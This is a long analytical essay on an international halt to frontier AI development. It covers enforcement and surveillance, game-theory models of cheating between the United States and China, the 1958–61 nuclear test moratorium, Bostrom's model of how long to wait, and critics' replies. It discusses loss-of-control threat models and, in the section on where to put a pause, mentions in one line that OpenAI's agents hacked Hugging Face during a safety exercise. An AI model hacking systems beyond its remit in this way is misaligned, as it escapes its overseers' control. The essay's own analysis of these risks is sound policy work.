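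Downloaded models would also make the halt harder to enforce. Small developers could train their own models on the outputs, so today's capabilities would get cheaper to copy even if nobody trained anything stronger. Users could also get better results from the downloaded models by using better software and more computing time, neither of which counts as training.

This may be tolerable while the models in circulation are not dangerous. Peter Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model broadly, to include one that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, or that somebody could modify to do so. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. An open-weight model of similar ability may follow within months, if it doesn't exist already. If such a model could do the work of an AI laboratory,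 limits on training would no longer be enough, and governments would have to monitor what people did with a handful of chips. A halt that started a year late would therefore remain harder to enforce, however strict its limits were.

### Would a long halt need a surveillance state?

Matthew Barnett thought in 2023 that sustaining a halt for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He noted that the human brain runs on about 12 watts, which shows how little hardware intelligence needs. Using one estimate of the brain's computing power, he reasoned that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which cost around $1 million at the time. MIRI's draft sets its threshold at the same number of operations. If an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, about a decade of ordinary hardware progress would cancel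 the increase. To stop algorithms from improving as well, governments would have to police what is normally free speech.

Barnett drew on Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become much stronger. Bostrom imagined a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear around the neck. Software would scan the recordings for forbidden activity and alert an officer. Bostrom was illustrating what prevention might require if one person could destroy a city, and was not proposing the tag for AI.

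Barnett also feared the damage would outlast the halt, much as decades of communist rule still influence how eastern Germans vote. Nora Belrose went further. She thought a global pause was unlikely to succeed, and that even a successful one would do more harm than good because the institutions enforcing it could become a permanent world tyranny.

Supporters of a halt can reply that inspectors would visit factories and data centres, not homes. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and few people regard it as a police state. This reply holds as long as a dangerous training run needs a large cluster. In the cost example, a home computer can produce a $1 billion capability after about ten years if the computing needed falls 3-fold a year and its price falls 1.4-fold, or after five years at Epoch AI's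 best guesses. If those rates slow to 1.3-fold and 1.1-fold, it takes 39 years. The 1 percent risk criterion in the earlier example also took 39 years to meet, even with the faster rate of safety research and no residual risk.

One participant in the 2023 debate replied to Barnett that governments could also ban research on algorithms and hardware, and that this would be much easier than building a police state. Governments would then monitor some thousands of specialists instead of everyone. This would be a serious intrusion on the specialists but a far smaller one overall, and it would work only if the research ban was effective.

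Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, but they expect the alternative to be worse. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a fair comparison for anyone who thinks such a system is likely soon, but it is less persuasive for Belrose, who expects the dangers of AI to be more manageable.

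*Pause For Thought* predicted instead that people would drop the halt before they accepted tyranny. If so, Belrose's outcome is less likely, but the halt would collapse with the original danger unsolved. The prediction is also more convincing if regulators demand total surveillance suddenly than if they work up to it gradually. A regulator could cut the permitted cluster from 16 chips to 12, and a year later to 9, without ever asking for much at once. Some governments already watch their citizens closely and might welcome the extra powers.

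Drafters could guard against this by writing a lower bound into the law, such as a rule that inspectors may never search homes or monitor ordinary personal computers. The halt would become unenforceable once dangerous training could run on those computers, and everyone would know in advance where enforcement would end.

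## Why the incentive to break a halt can grow

A halt needs more enforcement when its members would gain more by breaking it. When a halt begins, a government that cheated might get only slightly ahead of its rivals. After ten years of stalemate, cheating could gain it far more, even if its leaders' goals had not changed.

### Restraint as a repeated game

Game theory can model a halt as a game that two countries play every year, each choosing whether to keep the halt or develop frontier AI. A country gets T (the temptation) in a year when it cheats alone, R (the reward) when both hold back, and P (the punishment) when both race. If T is larger than R, R is larger than P, and a country does worst of all when it holds back while the other cheats, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by cheating in any single year although both prefer joint restraint to a race.

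Repetition can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose each country keeps the halt until the other breaks it, and then races for ever, a strategy known as a grim trigger. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a country puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Keeping the halt is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating is worth T this year and P in every later year, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

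δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With R = 3 and P = 1, which are invented values, the requirement depends on T as follows.

| T | Minimum weight on next year | Highest yearly discount rate at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.78 | 29% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 4% |

A president who cared only about years in office and had a 25 percent chance of losing office each year would have a weight of 0.75, and so would keep the halt when T is 5 and break it when T is 10. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* mentions the American election cycle as a reason a government might act against its country's long-term interest.

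A round lasts until the other side notices the cheating and responds, so slow detection also makes restraint harder. A country with a yearly weight of 0.90 would barely pass the test for T = 20. If its rival took two years to react, its weight per round would be 0.81, and it would fail.

### How a stalemate changes the payoffs

The overhang raises T, because a country that cheated in the tenth year of a halt could exploit ten years of hardware growth at once. T also rises because rivals have stopped advancing, unlike in an ordinary race, so a secret programme extends its lead every month it stays hidden.

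*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that waited a year before cheating would need only 8.6 months, and one that waited two years would need 5.7. The visible gap between the countries would stay the same, but the leader would have less and less time to react, and deterring the follower would take more and more monitoring.

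After 18.9 months in Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. But the AI Futures Project plan that motivated the model has the United States and China pausing for five years.

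A country is also more tempted to race when AGI is close. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) compares cautious with accelerated development in a game that ends when somebody builds AGI. If p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and the countries keep to fixed strategies, caution is stable when its ordinary benefits exceed those of accelerating by more than (1 − p)/p times the net gain from trying to be first. If that net gain is 10 and each round is a year, caution needs an advantage of only about 0.5 a year when AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, but 10 a year when the chance is 50 percent. A long overhang moves countries towards the second case, because whoever broke the halt might reach AGI quickly.

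Meanwhile R, the reward for keeping a halt, may fall. It includes both safety this year and the prospect of sharing in safe AI later. A government that no longer expects anyone to meet the exit criterion will stop counting that prospect. If this cut R from 3 to 1.5 while T stayed at 5, the minimum weight would rise from 0.50 to 0.88. If T had also grown to 20, the minimum would be 0.97.

The standard argument for an uncertain ending applies only weakly to a halt with a published end date. In that argument, when both players know which round is the last, neither can punish cheating in it, so both cheat. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and cooperation unravels back to the start. As Abraham and colleagues explain, an unknown ending can prevent this. But when a halt ends on a published date, everyone will be free to resume work afterwards. A country that cheated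 in the final month would gain roughly a month's head start, so T shrinks as the date approaches.

The grim trigger also assumes that there will be later rounds in which to punish a cheater, and AGI might end the game. Let w be the chance that cheating brings permanent dominance, so that the cheater receives T every year from then on. The minimum weight becomes

(T − R)/((1 − w)(T − P))

Even the most patient country would cheat once w reached 50 percent with T = 5, or 11 percent with T = 20. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024, writing that if the race is close, any arms-control arrangement around the arrival of superintelligence looks "extremely unstable" because one side could break out too easily.

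### When cheating would probably kill the cheater

These calculations treat superintelligence as a prize, but people who want a halt mostly think whoever builds it will lose control of it. Aguirre argues that the race could stop if its participants understood that they were in a "suicide race" they could not win.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post that quotes Aschenbrenner to disagree with him, expresses this as a condition. Let q be the chance that the builder loses control, W the value of winning and D the harm of a catastrophe. If doing nothing is worth zero, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q is greater than W/(W + D). For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, any risk above 10 percent makes building alone worse than doing nothing. Each country then prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

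The next table applies this to the earlier numbers, with a payoff of 20 for cheating successfully and −100 for a catastrophe. R stays at 3, and P falls along with T because a joint race is also dangerous.

| Chance of catastrophe | T | P | Minimum weight on next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 14 | −4 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 8 | −9 | 0.29 |
| 15% | 2 | −14 | None needed |
| 20% | −4 | −19 | None needed |

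The table is crude because a real catastrophe would end the game instead of recurring every year. At 15 percent, even a leader who didn't care about next year would keep the halt.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly concludes, without estimating the chance of losing control, that informed, rational states would race only if they believed that others would. The paper starts from the claim by advocates of a race that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, other nuclear powers might attack the project before it was finished, and losing control of the system would threaten the state that built it. Even a successful project could give its controllers enough power to end democracy at home.

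This is the best reason to expect a long halt to survive, because it holds even when the prize is large and leaders are impatient. But both sides must fear catastrophe enough, and the country that is behind may need to fear it more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives racing a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. With the paper's settings for a winner-takes-all contest between well-informed rivals, its formulas imply that two equally matched countries can both keep a pause if they consider catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. For a country far behind, that threshold approaches 4.2. If one country were far ahead and both put the ratio at 3, the leader would pause and the other would race.

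The paper leaves differences in belief between the two countries to future work, but those differences may be the main danger. If one government puts the risk at 15 percent and the other at 5, only the first will find the halt easy to keep. Fear may also fade as the officials who negotiated the halt retire without having seen a disaster.

Successful safety research could weaken the halt too. If it cut the risk from 15 percent to 5 and a cheater could use it, the minimum weight in the table would rise from nothing to 0.61. An exit criterion of 1 percent would then create a long period in which cheating looked fairly safe but restarting was still forbidden. Gan finds that safety research helps an agreement last, but in that calculation he assumes it makes only cooperation safer, not cheating.

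A developer may also believe that AI is dangerous mainly in other people's hands. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried about AI and hoped to build it more safely than others would. A government that believed its own scientists would be safer than others could consider a general race suicidal and still be tempted to start a secret project.

Fear also makes the threat of retaliation less believable. In one version of Gan's model, a race that starts at the beginning of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A leader that caught the follower cheating would prefer to keep waiting because joining the race would be so dangerous. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. Fear therefore helps preserve a halt when both countries feel it, but if only one does, the other may be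 able to cheat without retaliation.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The moratorium was voluntary and had no inspectors. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The negotiators could not agree on how to detect underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes, or on how many inspections to allow. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

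In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that this would help the Americans, but Khrushchev overruled him, and the first explosion came on 1 September. The Soviet Union carried out 57 tests that year, including one of 50 megatons, the largest human-made explosion in history. The United States answered with underground tests within about two weeks, but it was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

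The moratorium had lasted 34 months. Khrushchev announced the tests, and nobody could have missed them anyway, so it did not fail for lack of detection. He evidently judged that the gain was worth the response, and the response in kind took more than seven months. In 1963 the United States set up a programme to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests at short notice. Countries in an AI halt could likewise keep teams and data centres on standby, which would make the threat of retaliation more believable but also make cheating easier.

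Barnett lists the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing among the temporary halts that later became indefinite bans, because a 1963 treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He leaves out that the moratorium collapsed in between, when the Soviet Union broke it. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests than the world has seen in any other year. The 1963 treaty was narrower than the moratorium. It left underground testing legal, so both weapons programmes could continue and each side had much less to gain by cheating. This history is therefore weaker evidence than Barnett suggests that halts can become permanent, and it is a poor precedent for an AI halt that leaves developers no legal way to continue.

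### The United States and China in 2026

The United States has far more computing power than China. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres, but Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This estimate compares individual sites rather than total national capacity. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The two countries are still only months apart in AI capability.

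A country with few chips can stay close to the leader partly by learning from it. In Gan's main example, ideas spreading from the leader account for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. During a halt the leader produces no new ideas to copy, so a secret Chinese project would have to depend more and more on its own computing. That makes a halt easier to keep now than it would be after China had caught up in chips. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing as the leader, relying on its own research, could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months from the first day. In that case, no agreement would be possible at the baseline cost of monitoring.

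The gap gives the United States a different temptation, which is to break the halt early. It has the data centres to break out fastest, but its advantage would shrink every year if the halt let China keep building chip factories. An American president who expected the halt to fail eventually might prefer to break it while that advantage was still large. China would have to worry about this. In a version of Gan's model where the leader's breakout also gets faster as computing grows, the agreement stops being workable after 12.4 months instead of 18.9.

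There is also little sign yet of the shared fear that could offset these temptations. President Trump has refused to slow down. The LessWrong post notes that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but its author doesn't know what to make of this, and a speech commits him to little. Abraham and colleagues argue that if both governments think the benefits of coming first outweigh the risks, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments' behaviour in 2026 fits that description better than it fits shared fear.

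### Military exemptions and companies

Governments often exempt their armed forces from technology rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. A similar exemption in a halt would let each government develop frontier AI legally by calling it a military project. Each would suspect the other of doing so, and a government that held back while the other went ahead would get the worst payoff in the game. But without an exemption, the armed forces would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

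Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where a shared danger led rivals to restrain themselves. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme and maintained it for about two decades. The convention allowed research for protective purposes and had no inspectors. Soviet leaders surely knew that plagues were dangerous, but they seem to have trusted their own laboratories to contain them.

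Unlike countries, companies can be fined and their managers imprisoned by a government, which lowers T. Companies may also be less patient than countries. An investor who wants a return of 25 percent a year values next year's payoff at 0.80 times this year's, which is too low to make restraint worthwhile when T is 20. Most companies would still not risk a secret training run. They could instead lobby for an exemption, take military contracts or move to a country outside the halt, and the first to succeed would face competitors still bound by the halt.

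A national law can solve the problem between domestic companies, because it binds them all on the same day and none has to trust the others. But it doesn't bind their foreign competitors, so every company under the halt would have a reason to tell its government that foreign companies were cheating. The government might find that claim hard to check.

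## The benefits forgone and the best length for a halt

Even if nobody breaks a halt, people go without whatever more advanced AI would have given them. If that includes cures for most diseases, each extra year of the halt means more deaths, so an exit criterion can be too strict as well as too lax. Bostrom has made the most detailed attempt to calculate how long people should wait. He considers only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. For them, he argues, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

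### The break-even risk

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 more years to live. If a launch of superintelligence succeeded, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it failed, everyone would die at once. Let x be the chance of failure. Launching now gives a longer expected life than never launching if

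(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved incurable, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, a commenter objected that the same calculation would justify killing 97 percent of people to give the rest 1,400 years each. Bostrom replied that 97 percent is only the point at which life expectancy breaks even, and that he doesn't call it an acceptable risk. He acknowledges in the paper that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. The comparison also leaves out the option of using a halt to launch later at a lower risk.

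### How long to wait

Let m0 be the yearly death rate before a launch and m1 the rate after a successful one. Let P be the current risk of catastrophe, which research reduces at a rate r. Waiting another year cuts the chance of catastrophe by about rP. But a fraction m0 of people die during that year, and each of them loses a 1 − P chance of a very long life. The year itself is worth 1/1,400 of such a life, which is m1. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

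rP > m0(1 − P) − m1

and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P = (m0 − m1)/(r + m0)

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and r = 0.10, this is 19 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. The formula in Bostrom's appendix is equivalent, but his table gives 9.4 years because he assumes the risk falls by exactly 10 percent a year, which makes r about 0.105.

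The next table uses the same assumptions to compare stricter exit criteria.

| Launch when the risk reaches | Wait | People alive today who live to see it | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 100% | 700 |
| 19% | 9.5 years | 79% | 899 |
| 10% | 16 years | 67% | 856 |
| 5% | 23 years | 56% | 765 |
| 1% | 39 years | 38% | 546 |
| Never | – | – | 40 |

On these figures, launching on the first day, with a 50 percent chance that everyone dies, would be better for people than waiting 39 years for a risk of 1 percent. This result depends on the model's constant death rate, which is 2.5 percent a year from the start. The real figure is about 0.75 percent, since most deaths come in old age. With more realistic death rates, a little over half of the people now alive would probably survive a 39-year halt, and waiting would then be better than launching immediately.

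The best launch date also shifts as the death rate changes, because the rule uses the rate at the time of the decision. Among people alive today, that rate might be about 1.2 percent in 15 years, when they are older. The rule would then set the launch after about 16 years, at a risk of 10 percent. This is still far short of 39 years but well above the published figure.

### When safety research is slow

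In the model, slow progress on safety often justifies no halt at all. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of itself a year, waiting a year removes half a percentage point of risk. In that year 2.5 percent of people die, each of whom would have had an even chance of a very long life with an immediate launch. For a starting risk of 50 percent, launching immediately is best if r, the yearly rate at which the risk falls, is below about 0.024.

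Very fast progress also shortens the best delay, because the work is soon done. If the risk halves every year, the best delay is just under four years. The best delay is longest when progress is moderate, but for a starting risk of 50 percent it never exceeds about 9.6 years.

With no progress at all, the choice is between now and never, and never is better only if the risk exceeds 97 percent. Long waits do appear when the risk is high and progress is slow. With a risk of 95 percent that falls 1 percent a year, the formula gives 31.4 years. (The published table has 14.3, an error that a LessWrong reader found.)

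These results for slow progress depend heavily on the model's assumptions. With a 50 percent risk and no progress, the best choice changes from "launch now" to "never" if people value each year of life 3 percent less than the year before it. It changes back to "launch now" if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good. A model this sensitive to its discount rate is a poor basis for a decision about extinction. With progress of 10 percent a year, however, the best length for a halt in Bostrom's main tables stays between 6.7 and 11.3 years.

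The model is more useful for choosing the form of an exit criterion than for setting a date. Its rule, like the standard Carlsmith favours, compares what another year of research would gain with what would be lost by waiting. In the earlier example, a residual risk of 2 percent turned the 1 percent criterion into a permanent ban, but under this rule it moves the best launch date by only about two months. The rule can be met even if AI never becomes safe, which some people will consider its main fault.

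### Where to put the pause

In a longer version of the model, Bostrom drops the assumption that safety research advances at a steady rate. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once developers have built it but not yet deployed it widely, researchers can test the real system and use its abilities in their own work. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress at that stage, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. The best pause usually comes between building AGI and deploying it widely, and lasts from a few months to a few years. In many of his scenarios, it is also better to reach that stage sooner.

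If he is right, a halt now would come too early and would keep people from building the system they could learn most from. But he assumes the burst of progress rather than measuring it. The plan also requires that researchers can safely study a finished system before its launch, but OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

### What success would bring

The table changes one assumption at a time in the basic example, with a starting risk of 50 percent and r at 0.10.

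| Assumption | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 19% | 9.5 years |
| Success gives people 60 more years, not 1,400 | 6.7% | 20 years |
| Success ends death altogether | 20% | 9.2 years |
| Ordinary medicine first doubles remaining life to 80 years | 10% | 16 years |
| Ordinary medicine first cuts the death rate by 90% | 1.7% | 34 years |
| Safety research goes twice as fast | 11% | 7.7 years |

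Raising the figure of 1,400 years to a million would hardly change the best launch date, although some readers called the figure arbitrary and one thought that a million years would make an immediate launch best in nearly every case. A delay in rolling out the new treatments wouldn't change the date much either, since it would follow a launch at any time. The date depends far more on whether superintelligence can defeat ageing and whether anything else can.

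Bostrom agrees about the second point. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. A LessWrong commenter complained that he examines this possibility without estimating how likely it is, although he gives safety research eight detailed scenarios. Bostrom answered, without giving a number, that progress on longevity has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Others suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom thought there was a decent chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, but noted that almost nobody signs up.

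The model also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten did, the break-even risk in the choice between now and never would fall from 97 to 77 percent, and if only one in a hundred did, it would fall to 25 percent.

People's interests differ by age as well. Under the rule, the best time to launch is within a month for somebody with ten years left to live, and after 13 years for somebody with 60. Bostrom points out that this could prolong a halt indefinitely. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may favour waiting for decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons to wait will have replaced them.

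### Häggström and the LessWrong critics

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), calls Bostrom's conclusion abhorrent. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although his earlier work did much to persuade others that future generations matter, and that he considers little besides the length and quality of people's lives. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and says that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

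Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point on LessWrong, writing that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel. He admitted that the wish for the world not to end belongs to an analysis he had set aside.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he doesn't consider this the right moral view overall. He thinks it deserves some weight among others, and that governments in practice spend far more on the living than on the distant future. Habryka replied that governments do care whether their countries have a future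 at all, even if they discount it.

Habryka's argument is stronger here. A politician who ignores people in the year 3000 would still regard human extinction as much worse than eight billion separate deaths. The consent argument is harder to apply, because a long halt also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it. But polls suggest that most of the people who would face that risk currently want AI to slow down.

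Häggström and Kulveit both say the paper commits a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when criticized. The paper states that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", but it also says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy. Bostrom conceded that people might well quote it the way Kulveit feared.

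Even a modest concern for future people lengthens the best wait. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait then rises from eight months to 11 years. In the basic example here, the same sacrifice extends the wait from 9.5 years to about 20 and reduces the risk at launch from 19 percent to 7 percent.

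### Ten million years

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* counts everyone who might ever live. By its most conservative estimate, each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies means 100 trillion fewer possible lives. Yet it concludes that safety matters much more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than 1 percent of the time available. Reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than ten million years.

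Matthew Barnett objected in 2023 that the argument needs four assumptions, none of which he found compelling:

- Twice as many settled galaxies are twice as good.
- Replacing everyone now alive with other people would cost nothing morally.
- The delay would not change how good the eventual civilisation is.
- People should not discount the future at all.

He thought the third was weak on the facts. He asked why we should worry so much about giving AI the right values if millions of years of cultural and biological change would leave our descendants' values acceptable to us. A defender could reply that an AI might differ from us far more than our descendants would. Barnett's objection is still a good one against a delay of ten million years, but it has little force against a delay of 40 years, in which values would change about as much as they have since the 1980s.

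Ten million years is also an exchange rate and not a recommended wait, because humanity would face other dangers during the delay. Suppose the only aim is for humanity to survive, and that causes other than AI have a chance λ of destroying it each year. The launch rule keeps its form, with λ in place of m0 and nothing in place of m1:

P = λ/(r + λ)

Toby Ord's informal estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) for dangers other than AI add up to roughly 9 percent over a century, or about 0.1 percent a year. With r at 0.10, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI falls to 1 percent, after 39 years. The 1 percent criterion is therefore about right for people who care only about humanity's survival, although it looked far too strict for people who care only about those now alive. If the other dangers were ten times greater, the best criterion would be 9 percent, reached after 17 years.

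### How much risk economic growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long people should use an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone each year. He values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being (log utility), the best period of use is

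1/0.01 − 6/0.10 = 40 years

Consumption would rise about 50-fold. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says the result means that people with these preferences would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If the yearly risk doubled to 2 percent, the formula would give a negative number, meaning they should not use the AI at all.

The result depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, the best period is only 4.5 years and the total risk is about 4 percent. Longer lives lose value more slowly than extra money, and Bostrom notes that people in Jones's model accept much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. The case against a long halt is therefore stronger if AI would cure diseases than if it would mainly make people rich.

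Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended Jones's model to cover pauses. After a coding error was corrected in August 2025, the extended model's results imply that some pause is better than none under certain settings.

Jones's later work supports spending money to make AI safe sooner. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an American. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. In the basic example, doubling the rate of safety research would shorten the best wait by almost two years and nearly halve the risk at launch, which would help both those who want a long halt and those who want a short one.

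### Delay and permanent loss

A 25-year halt might as well be permanent for someone who dies in its twentieth year, but for humanity as a whole a long delay is very different from a permanent ban. Bostrom's usual definition of an existential catastrophe includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. In a 2013 paper he listed permanent stagnation as one form, in which people survive but never develop most of the technology they could have had. If superintelligence is necessary for most of what the future could contain, a permanent ban would be a case of permanent stagnation.

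Even Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem to want that. Bostrom notes their suggestion that researchers made exceptionally intelligent by genetic engineering could eventually guide the transition.

People who want a temporary halt should therefore ask how likely it is to become permanent. Suppose a halt would reduce the risk from AI from 10 percent to 1 percent, but has a chance q of never ending. If a future without superintelligence were worth nothing by comparison, the halt would improve humanity's prospects only if q were below 9 percent. If such a future were half as good, q could be as high as 18 percent. If the starting risk were 50 percent and a future without superintelligence were again worth nothing, q could be almost 50 percent. A large chance of stagnation is therefore acceptable only to someone who puts the danger from AI well above a few percent.

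Stagnation may also end in extinction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) assume that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on the level of technology. If technology stops advancing for good, the yearly risk stays constant, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. In their framework, moving quickly through dangerous levels of technology lowers the total risk.

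Their result applies less directly to a halt on AI alone, because it concerns a stop to all technology. Under an AI halt, other fields would go on producing both vaccines and new weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risks that come from *developing* a technology rather than from having it, such as the risk from an AI with unknown but immediate effects. Stopping development removes such a risk for as long as the stop lasts, while slowing development may or may not reduce the total risk. People who want a halt mostly fear this type of risk. The argument also doesn't make it urgent to end a halt within a few decades, since at 0.1 percent a year the risk from everything else adds up to about 4 percent over 40 years.

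### What people would keep during a halt

The models above leave out anything AI contributes to life before superintelligence. Existing systems would stay legal under most proposals, and they would become more useful for years as they got cheaper to run and companies learned where they help. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and did not supply more than half until around 1920, partly because owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit.

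During a halt, existing chatbots could continue to tutor students, translate, write software and help scientists search the literature. Narrow medical systems would be even less affected, since they need far less computing than a frontier model. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would still help chemists look for drugs. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29 percent more breast cancers and had 44 percent less work reading scans. Health services could spend much of a ten-year halt adopting tools like these.

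A halt might barely delay some advances. A new drug typically takes about ten years to get through development and trials, and a more capable model can't directly shorten the time doctors need to observe patients. For this reason, Bostrom expects that AI just short of AGI would take a long time to reduce death rates. He expects much more from superintelligence, including treatments that restore old people to youthful health. Nobody yet knows how much of that existing models and human researchers could achieve together, but the more they achieve, the longer a halt can reasonably last.

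The strictest halts would also forfeit some of these benefits if governments switched off chips they could not monitor or defined superintelligence broadly enough to outlaw models already in use. A law that explicitly protected existing models and narrow medical research would reduce the benefits lost during a long halt, though someone would have to check that nobody used the exemption to build more powerful AI.

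## The argument that only an open-ended halt is honest

Many people who accept that a long halt would be expensive still refuse to give it an end date or an easy exit criterion. They think that either would claim knowledge nobody has. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe.
2. Nobody can say when that will change.
3. If a superintelligence escapes human control, nobody can undo the mistake.
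4. People who impose a risk on others must first show that it is acceptable.

If all four are true, lawmakers can't vouch for the safety they promise when they let development restart on a set date, or after a test that developers could pass without solving the problem. On this view, an honest halt has to be open-ended.

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to holding this position, but in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on their book's website, they say it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They call "now or never" a false choice and argue that the real choice is between rushing ahead and taking the time to do the job properly. They don't estimate how long that would take.

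### What nobody knows

Few researchers would dispute that nobody can yet show how to make a superintelligence safe. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. That leaves about the same chance that people survive alongside a technology nobody understands well enough to vouch for.

Barnett was more hopeful in 2023. He thought that companies had ordinary commercial reasons to train AI to be kind and patient, and that most advanced systems might turn out more ethical than most people. Even if he was right, nobody could have demonstrated it in advance, so the premise still holds. But it shows only that a demonstration is missing. Whether that justifies a halt depends on who must provide the demonstration and how strong it must be.

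### A date and a test

For more than 350 years, mathematicians could not say when anyone would prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but they knew what a proof would have to establish. Scientists disagree even about what would count as explaining consciousness. Safe superintelligence lies somewhere between the two. Researchers can name evidence they would want, such as a method that correctly predicts how a much more capable model will behave before anyone trains it, but they don't know whether that would be enough.

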